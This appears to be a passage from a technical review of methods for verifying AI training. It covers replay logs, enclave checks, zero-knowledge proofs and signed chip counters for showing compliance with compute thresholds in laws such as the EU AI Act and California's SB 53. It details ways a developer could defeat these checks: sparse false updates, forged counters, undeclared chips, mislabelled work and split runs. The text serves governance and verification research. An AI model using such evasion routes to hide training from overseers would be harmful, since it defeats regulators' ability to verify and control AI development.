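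Recording the rounding direction for every value would introduce new errors. If the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor has 1.9999, copying "down" would give the auditor 1. The trainer therefore doesn't record a direction for values very close to a permitted number.

With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and when fine-tuning GPT-2. The extra precision would make large runs much slower. Nvidia rates the A100 at about one sixteenth as many operations per second for 64-bit matrix products as for 16-bit ones. A run with 16-bit weights might need only 32-bit intermediate values, but the GPT-2 result does not show how well this would work for a frontier model.

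The auditor needs the data, the architecture and the random seed, and obtains the weights by repeating the run, so the developer can't keep any of these secret from the auditor. The client must trust the auditor to do the work honestly, although several auditors can check one another. The auditor also needs about as much computing power as the trainer, which for a frontier run would mean a second cluster.

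### Replaying one update in a hundred

*Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, describes a system in which the trainer's own machines replay about 1% of the updates during training. A supervising program chooses these updates at random and writes the replay results to a signed log. For every update, replayed or not, the log also contains hashes of the data and the optimizer's state, and a fingerprint of the weights before and after.

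To make the fingerprint, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of fixed vectors and hashes the results. Suppose one row of the matrix is (2, 5, 1) and the only vector is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), so the product is 5. Changing any one weight changes the product, but adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second leaves it at 5. With more vectors, a trainer has to change more weights in the same row to keep the fingerprint intact. The next recorded update must start from weights with the same fingerprint, which makes it difficult to swap the weights between updates.

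For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Replaying 1% of the updates adds only about 1% to the arithmetic, so most of the extra time probably comes from copying, hashing and fingerprinting. The system can do part of the copying while the GPUs wait for data from each other. On a single GPU that is always busy, it can do less of this work without slowing training.

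The researchers added, removed and replaced training texts and measured how often the system detected the change. It detected almost every attack that would be large enough to affect the model, judging by earlier studies of data poisoning. But these tests spread the false data evenly over the run. If the log contains a consistent record of a false update, replaying 1% of updates has only a 1% chance of catching it. The run would have to contain 299 false updates for the replay to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

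The trainer doesn't have to share the training data. To check whether a particular text was used in training, a verifier needs the log, the starting state and the final weights. The system therefore suits models with published weights, while the developer of a closed model would have to give the verifier access.

The verifier must also trust the supervising program, even though it runs on a machine that the trainer controls. *Training Witnesses* relies on white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately obscured code, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge, extract or alter that code. This is a strong assumption, because cryptographers broke the early white-box design that the paper cites within about two years of that design's publication, although later designs differ. The security proof assumes something stronger, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, but the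 measured system uses the obscured code for speed.

Differences between types of GPU matter less here because the replay runs the same compiled program on the trainer's hardware, but the program must still give the same result every time it runs.

### Running sampled blocks in trusted hardware

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave, a secure area of a processor, for the check. The machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what happens inside an enclave, and outsiders can use the processor to confirm which program is running there. The paper's system, AFTUNE, is for clients who send data to a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret.

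A large model does not fit in the enclave's memory, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. While ordinary GPUs train the model, the provider saves the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each block, along with the weights and optimizer state at the block's first and last steps. The provider sends hashes of all these values to the client. After training, the client picks blocks for the enclave to rerun, and the enclave reports whether the results match.

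Recording these values added 11 to 28% to the training time of Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36% to that of Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the size of the blocks. It added 25 to 83% for two image models. Training one of the image models entirely inside the enclave took 31 times as long as ordinary training.

Checking one block of Llama-3.1-8B, which covers four layers and eight steps, takes 48 seconds. A run with 2,048 examples, 16 per step, has 128 such blocks, so checking all of them would take 1.7 hours of enclave time, about 98 times as long as the plain training run. Several enclaves can share this work without using the GPUs, and checking 5% of the blocks would take about 5 minutes. The saved values also need storage. For Qwen3-14B, they take up 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 examples, so 200,000 examples would require at least 17 terabytes.

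The table lists some of the detection rates that Jin and colleagues calculated for this run, with the same block size.

| Deviation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping 25% of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
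| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Splitting each step by layers makes a complete replacement easier to find, because the replacement affects every block in that step. Altering 10% of the weights can affect just one block, so the client has to check half of the run for a 50% chance of finding the change. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection would permanently destroy trust in the provider, so even a modest chance of detection could deter cheating. How well this deterrent works depends on what the provider stands to gain by cheating.

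The client supplies the data but never sees the weights, while the provider sees both. The client must trust the processor's manufacturer and the enclave's security. A regulator could use the same method to check a developer, but would need separate evidence of where the data came from.

The enclave and the GPUs round differently, so the enclave accepts small differences between their results. In the training tests, a successful attack on the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the normal rounding error in a block. This comparison does not account for the slow drift that any tolerance allows over a long run. In the inference tests, the rounding error of a common 16-bit format was large enough to hide some attacks, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for inference.

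### Proving only the sampled steps

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the enclave, so the verifier would not need to access the run or trust a chip manufacturer. Balan and colleagues describe two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that use such proofs to verify randomly selected parts of training. Xia and colleagues list the approach as an open problem for large models. They ask how far the overhead of the commitments can be reduced, which values the developer should store or recompute, and how many samples give adequate detection.

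Multiplying each overhead estimated for a frontier run by the fraction of steps to prove gives a rough estimate of the compute that the proofs would add to a run of 500,000 steps.

| Overhead of proving a step | 299 steps (95% detection at *f* = 1%) | 29,956 steps (95% detection at *f* = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 (zkLLM) | 114% of the training compute | 114 times the training compute |
| 550 (VeriLoRA) | 33% | 33 times |
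| 120 (Attestable's claim) | 7.2% | 7.2 times |

These figures are subject to the same uncertainties as the original overheads. They also exclude the work of linking each sampled step to the published hashes. With ordinary hashes, this requires proving a hash computation over all the weights.

A commitment that sumcheck can open directly would avoid this. The developer would then need such a commitment at every step, because it cannot know in advance which steps the verifier will choose. With the elliptic-curve commitments that Liang and colleagues timed, committing to the weights alone would add 65 to 74% to the training compute of a dense model with 4 million tokens per batch. Committing once every ten steps would reduce this to about 7%, but each sampled segment would then contain ten steps, so proving 299 segments would take ten times as much work.

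## Proving only that training compute stayed below or above a threshold

Several laws impose duties on developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. To show whether a training run exceeded that threshold, a developer has to prove only the total number of operations, not that each one was correct. This can take far less computation than proving even a few hundred training steps.

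### The legal limits

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The European Commission can change this number as technology develops, according to the current wording on its *Article 51* page. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The RAISE Act uses the same number in the text published by the New York State Senate, as does a new Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In South Korea, 10²⁶ operations is one of several criteria, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

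| Law | Limit | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, alongside other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |
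| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every limit in the table, so the developer of such a run could not prove that it stayed below any of them. A proof would help a developer who is near a limit and claims to be under it, or a government that has promised another government not to exceed a limit.

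California's definition also covers developers who intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations. A proof about past work cannot rule out that intention, so the developer would have to keep renewing the proof during the run. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

### "At least" and "at most"

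A developer can support a claim that training used at least 10²⁵ operations by showing that the work was done, for example by proving a random sample of the training steps. Any other computation the developer ran doesn't affect the claim. A cloud company might use such a proof to show a customer that it did the training they paid for.

A proof about declared work cannot show that training used at most 10²⁵ operations, because it cannot rule out other relevant work that was not declared. Even a full proof of training that starts from public random weights leaves a gap, because the developer could have used any amount of undeclared compute to generate the training data with another model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models count that compute toward the training total unless the data are publicly accessible.

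To prove an upper limit, the developer therefore has to account for its other chips and workloads. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes proving which runs took place as part of showing that a forbidden run did not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar method called compute accounting, in which the developer proves that none of its workloads contributed to a forbidden run and that together they used the full capacity of its data centers. If the chips could have done at most *C* operations and permitted work took at least *W*, at most *C* − *W* operations remain for a hidden run.

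Rated speed is a poor measure of *C*, so the verifier needs to know how many operations the chips actually did. At their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s could do 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations in 145 days. A run at 40% of that speed uses 5 × 10²⁶ and leaves 7.5 × 10²⁶ unexplained, more than seven times California's limit. To leave less than 10²⁵ unexplained, the declared work would have to use more than 99.2% of the rated capacity, which no real training run does.

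### A proof from signed counters

Suppose every chip has a counter that goes up with each operation and that nobody can reset, along with a secret key for signing readings. Each reading contains the chip's identity, the time and the value of the counter. The developer commits to the readings and proves four things:

1. Every reading carries a valid signature from a chip on an agreed list.
2. Every chip on the list has a reading at the start and end of the period, and at each agreed time in between.
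3. No chip's counter goes down between readings.
4. The increases add up to no more than the limit.

For example, the counters of three chips might go from 10, 20 and 5 to 40, 45 and 35. The increases are 30, 25 and 30, for a total of 85. If the limit is 100, the developer proves that 100 − 85 = 15 lies between 0 and 127 by splitting it into seven bits. If the total were 120, the difference would be −20. In a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, −20 is represented by a number close to 2²⁵⁵, which does not fit into seven bits, so the proof would fail. To prove a total of at least 80, the developer shows in the same way that 85 − 80 is not negative.

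The numbers in a real run are larger but still easy to handle. An H100 that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes 5 × 10²¹ in 145 days, and counting them needs a 73-bit counter. The total for 100,000 chips needs 89 bits.

A theorem from October 2026 shows why the chips have to sign their readings. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that some claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory test, have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the prover and verifier may compute for a very long time. In their counterexample, the verifier must consult the source directly, and its question reveals the secret. If the source signs its answers, however, every such claim has a zero-knowledge proof under a standard assumption about hash functions. A chip's counter is an outside source because nobody can calculate its value from public information.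 The signature turns a reading into ordinary data that a standard proof can handle. The verifier must still trust the signer to sign only genuine readings and to keep its key private.

### What the proof would cost

With one reading at the start and one at the end, 100,000 chips produce 200,000 readings. Hourly readings over 145 days come to 3,481 per chip, or about 348 million in total.

Committing to the readings is quick. If each hourly reading consists of four numbers, there are 1.4 billion values in total. Committing to them and proving one opening would take about 40 minutes on a server CPU, at the rate Xia and colleagues cite for a hash-based scheme.

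Most of the work goes into proving that the signatures are valid. To check a common type of signature, the verifier multiplies two points on an elliptic curve by numbers of about 250 bits. If the curve suits the prover's field, the multiplications take roughly ten constraints per bit, or 5,000 per signature. If a chip used the widely used ECDSA scheme, its signatures would be much harder to prove, because ECDSA arithmetic uses a different field. The open-source circuit circom-ecdsa needs about 1.5 million constraints per ECDSA signature.

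The developer can save work by having each chip keep a running hash, which combines every new reading with the hash of all earlier ones. The chip then signs only the first reading and the final hash. A hash function designed for proofs takes roughly 300 constraints per reading.

The table gives estimated proving times based on the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, whose GPU prover takes 215 milliseconds for a circuit with 2²⁵ multiplications. The estimates assume that one constraint is equivalent to one multiplication. The last two columns use the speeds of the earlier GPU provers and the CPU in the same benchmark.

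| Design | Constraints | Lu and colleagues' prover | Earlier GPU provers | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings per chip | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 6 seconds | 4 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Hourly readings, each signed | 1.7 × 10¹² | 3.1 hours | 4.7 days | 123 days |
| Hourly readings in a running hash | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 11 minutes | 6.8 hours | 7.5 days |
| Two readings per chip, ECDSA | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 32 minutes | 19 hours | 21 days |
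| Hourly readings, each signed with ECDSA | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 39 days | 3.8 years | 101 years |

These estimates are extrapolated from a single circuit size, and nobody appears to have built such a proof. The larger proofs would not fit on one machine, so the prover would have to split them into parts, which it could prove in parallel. The benchmark should still be a better guide to signature checks than to neural networks, because signature checks contain no large matrix products.

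The training run takes 348 million GPU-hours, so a proof that takes 3.1 hours on one GPU adds about one part in 100 million to the GPU time. Even the slowest GPU estimate in the table, 3.8 years, adds only about 0.01%. At the overheads estimated earlier, a full proof of the same run would need at least 120 additional clusters.

The proof takes so little computation because the amount depends on the number of counter readings, not the number of operations. If every chip were twice as fast, each counter would need one more bit, but the number of readings would stay the same. If the run were ten times as long, proving it would take ten times as long with hourly readings, but no longer with two readings per chip.

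Another design checks the signatures outside the proof. Each chip hides the increase in its counter inside an elliptic-curve commitment and signs the commitment instead of the reading. The verifier checks the signatures directly and adds up the commitments. The sum is a commitment to the total, so the developer only has to prove that this one hidden number is below the limit, which takes a fraction of a second. At roughly 100 microseconds per signature, one processor core would check 200,000 signatures in 20 seconds and 348 million in about ten hours. The verifier would learn how many chips took part and when, but not how much work each did.

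### False counters and missing chips

The proof establishes only the sum of the signed readings. If a chip's counter is wrong, the total is wrong, but the proof is still valid.

Signed counters of this kind are so far only a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an architecture called FlexHEG, in which an additional processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure would track a chip's operations and keep the developer from counting the same work twice. Both sides would have to trust whoever makes that processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the need for such trust by recording the data that enter and leave a cluster. These records give evidence of compute use, which the verifier must then check by other means.

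How the chips store their keys affects how much a developer gains by extracting one. If every chip has its own key, the developer can forge readings only for chips it has broken into. At the speed of the example run, it would need to falsify the readings of 20,000 chips to hide 10²⁶ operations over 145 days. If the manufacturer has a copy of every key, a single leak could expose enough keys to do this.

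Leaving chips off the list is probably easier than forging readings, because the proof shows that every listed chip has its readings but cannot show that the list is complete. A separate cluster of 2,000 H100s, 2% of the size of the declared cluster, could carry out a run of 10²⁵ operations in 145 days. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly excludes undeclared compute from its scope.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on accounting for all large-scale AI compute, and argues that this is less intrusive than accounting for other resources, such as electricity or algorithms. The list of chips must come from sources other than the proof, such as sales records, import data or inspections. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the developer's readings match the list, but it provides no evidence that the list is complete.

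For small companies, a complete list of their chips may be all the verifier needs. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 4,000 of them could perform at most about 10²⁶ operations in 145 days. In the same time, 400 could perform at most about 10²⁵, the EU limit.

### Assigning the work to one run

A developer with 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days if all the chips' work counted. Some of that work may be running finished models for customers, which does not count as training. The developer therefore has to divide the readings among jobs, which requires more than two readings per chip.

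The proof can easily add up the counter readings that carry a particular label. But if the developer's own software assigns the labels, it can label part of a training run as customer service. The readings would not reveal this, because both kinds of work consist mainly of matrix products. Under EU rules, whether an operation counts can also depend on what happens later. If a model writes 100 texts and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, provided the data are not public. None of it has to count if the experiment fails and the developer discards the results.

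A developer can also split a run. Suppose it trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then starts a "new" run of the same size from the finished weights. Each run is below California's limit, but the law adds them together because it counts material modifications to an earlier model. A proof could do the same by committing to the first and last weights of each run and adding the totals when one run starts from the weights another ended with.

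The developer could defeat this check by changing a single weight between the runs, so that the commitments no longer match. The proof would therefore have to show that any run without a declared predecessor started from random weights. If the random seed is public, the verifier can generate those weights and compute the commitment without the developer's help, but doing so reveals the size of the model. The verifier also needs evidence that the chips started from those weights, which the counter does not record.

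In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The modifier could prove it stayed below that threshold by showing that three times its own compute total is less than the original total. This is another simple comparison of sums, but the original developer would have to supply a signed total too.

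### Which operations count

The prover and verifier also need a rule for counting operations. The European Commission says developers should count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore does not change the count for a given model, but a chip can then reach the threshold in about half the time.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois count integer operations, but it is less clear whether the EU AI Act does, because it measures compute in floating-point operations. Read literally, the Act would not count most of the computation by a developer who trained in integers to make a proof easier.

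The Commission's guidelines do not specify how to count sparse arithmetic. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications in a matrix product if two of every four weights are zero. A counter could record only the multiplications the chip performed or all those in the full product, twice as many. This choice could determine whether a run exceeds the legal limit.

The guidelines also exclude some work that a chip would count, such as recomputing activations to save memory. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the work from six to eight operations per weight and token, so the chip's count would be 33% higher than the legal amount. The developer could still use that count to prove that compute was at most some limit, because subtracting the excluded work only lowers the total. To prove that compute was at least some amount, the developer would first have to subtract the excluded work.

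Other exclusions depend on the purpose of the work. The Commission leaves out safety tests, the training of reward models, and the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. The safest proof counts all of these. If that puts the total over the threshold, the developer has to argue for exclusions that no compute counter can confirm.

Current EU practice requires much less precision than a proof would give. Developers may use any estimate they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could really have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit.

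### What a series of answers gives away

The design with signatures inside the proof hides the individual readings, the labels and the total. The verifier still learns the limit and the period, and can estimate the number of readings from the size of the computation, which is public. The developer can disguise the number of chips by adding dummy entries.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only whether the statement is true, but a verifier that can choose the threshold each time can combine the answers to narrow down the total compute. Suppose it knows that the total lies between 0 and 10²⁶ operations. It first asks for a proof that the total is below 5 × 10²⁵. If the developer cannot give one, the verifier asks about 7.5 × 10²⁵, and so on, halving the range each time. After ten questions, it knows the total to within 10²³ operations. If it also knows the number of weights, it can divide the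 total by six times that number to estimate how many tokens the developer trained on, which companies often keep secret.

Fixed limits can also reveal information if the developer repeats the proof. In the example run, the total passes 10²⁵ after about 3 days and 10²⁶ after about 29. A developer who proves every day that the total is still below each limit has to stop once the total passes that limit, which reveals the day it was crossed. The run performs 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the 26 days between the crossings, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, from which a rival could work out that the cluster has about 100,000 H100s.

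Better cryptography would not prevent this. The two sides have to agree beforehand on a few limits and dates, and on how the developer may respond when it cannot give a proof.

### Estimating compute from the architecture or the loss

A developer could avoid counters by declaring the model's size and the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts this method and gives the formula 6 × parameters × tokens for some large dense models. Proving that the product of two hidden numbers is below a limit takes almost no computation, but the result is only as reliable as the two numbers.

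A proof that covers only the size of the committed dataset could understate training compute, because a developer can train on the same data many times. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, going through the dataset 164 times. The correct total is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, but a proof of dataset size alone would support a figure of only 9.5 × 10²⁰.

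A smaller error arises with long texts, because the formula omits the computation of attention scores. The Commission considers this acceptable if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For 128,000 tokens, that is about 10,700 parameters, which any language model exceeds. The model's width would be a better test, because attention scores increase the operation count by a fraction of roughly text length / (12 × width). For Llama 3.1 405B, which is 16,384 wide, training on texts of 128,000 tokens would take about 65% more operations than the formula gives.

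A verifier could also infer compute from the finished model's loss, which an outcome proof can establish. Larger runs usually reach a lower loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced it by only 11%. On that curve, a 1% error in the expected loss changes the estimated compute by 22%.

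Training methods also improve. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same loss two years later with an eighth of the operations, so a low loss is weak evidence of a large run. A developer can also submit an early checkpoint or damage the model on purpose, so a high loss is even weaker evidence of a small run.

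### Proofs of useful work

*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, by Ilan Komargodski, Itamar Schen and Omri Weinstein (2025), describes a way to turn ordinary matrix products into evidence of work. The method is meant for cryptocurrencies, whose miners prove their effort by computing hashes that have no other use.

To multiply *A* and *B*, the chip first derives a noise matrix for each from a hash of the inputs and adds it. It then multiplies the two noisy matrices block by block and hashes the intermediate results. If the hash falls below a target, the chip wins a ticket. Finally, it subtracts the effect of the noise to recover *AB*.

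Each noise matrix is the product of an *n* × *r* and an *r* × *n* matrix, with *r* much smaller than *n*. On a direct count, creating the noise and removing its effect takes about 12*n*²*r* operations, compared with 2*n*³ for the product itself. For *n* = 8,192 and *r* = 64, this adds 4.7% to the operation count. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a cheating miner cannot gain a significant advantage over an honest one.

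Each product has the same small chance of winning, so the number of winning tickets gives an estimate of the number of products. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would contain about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ products of this size. If the target lets 10,000 of them win on average, the estimate is accurate to about 1%. The developer would then need zero-knowledge proofs only for the winning products.

Tickets can support a claim that compute reached a threshold, but not that it stayed below one, because a chip that multiplies matrices in the ordinary way wins no tickets. They also do not show what the work was for, since random matrices win tickets as often as those from a training run.

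### Zero-knowledge proof or trusted auditor

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements want the privacy that zero-knowledge proofs provide, but doubt that the proofs are fast enough. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that any method for verifying workloads must protect user data and intellectual property, and that such methods could be especially useful between parties with little trust in each other. It also warns that some versions could give governments far-reaching control over AI chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and proposes instead that both sides agree on a neutral cluster to run the checks.

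Shavit objects to proofs of the training computation, and the overheads measured since 2023 support that objection. The objection does not apply to a proof about signed counters, which could take minutes or hours. The weaker points of a threshold claim are the counters, the list of chips and the assignment of work to runs.

An auditor can investigate all three by opening the enclosures, comparing the list of chips with invoices and electricity use, and asking engineers what a job was for. It could also read the 348 million signed readings and check them in about ten hours on one processor core. Balan and colleagues point out that a developer can open a public commitment for a regulator or use it in a zero-knowledge proof for others, so an audit and a proof can use the same records.

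Some laws already provide for this kind of access. The European Commission can request information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must keep trade secrets confidential. Illinois will require developers to hire independent auditors from January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Under such laws, a zero-knowledge proof would mainly help a developer convince the public or its competitors, who have no right to see the records. It would be more useful between rival governments that cannot agree on an auditor. Those governments would still have to agree on who makes the counters, and each would need a way to look for chips the other had not declared.
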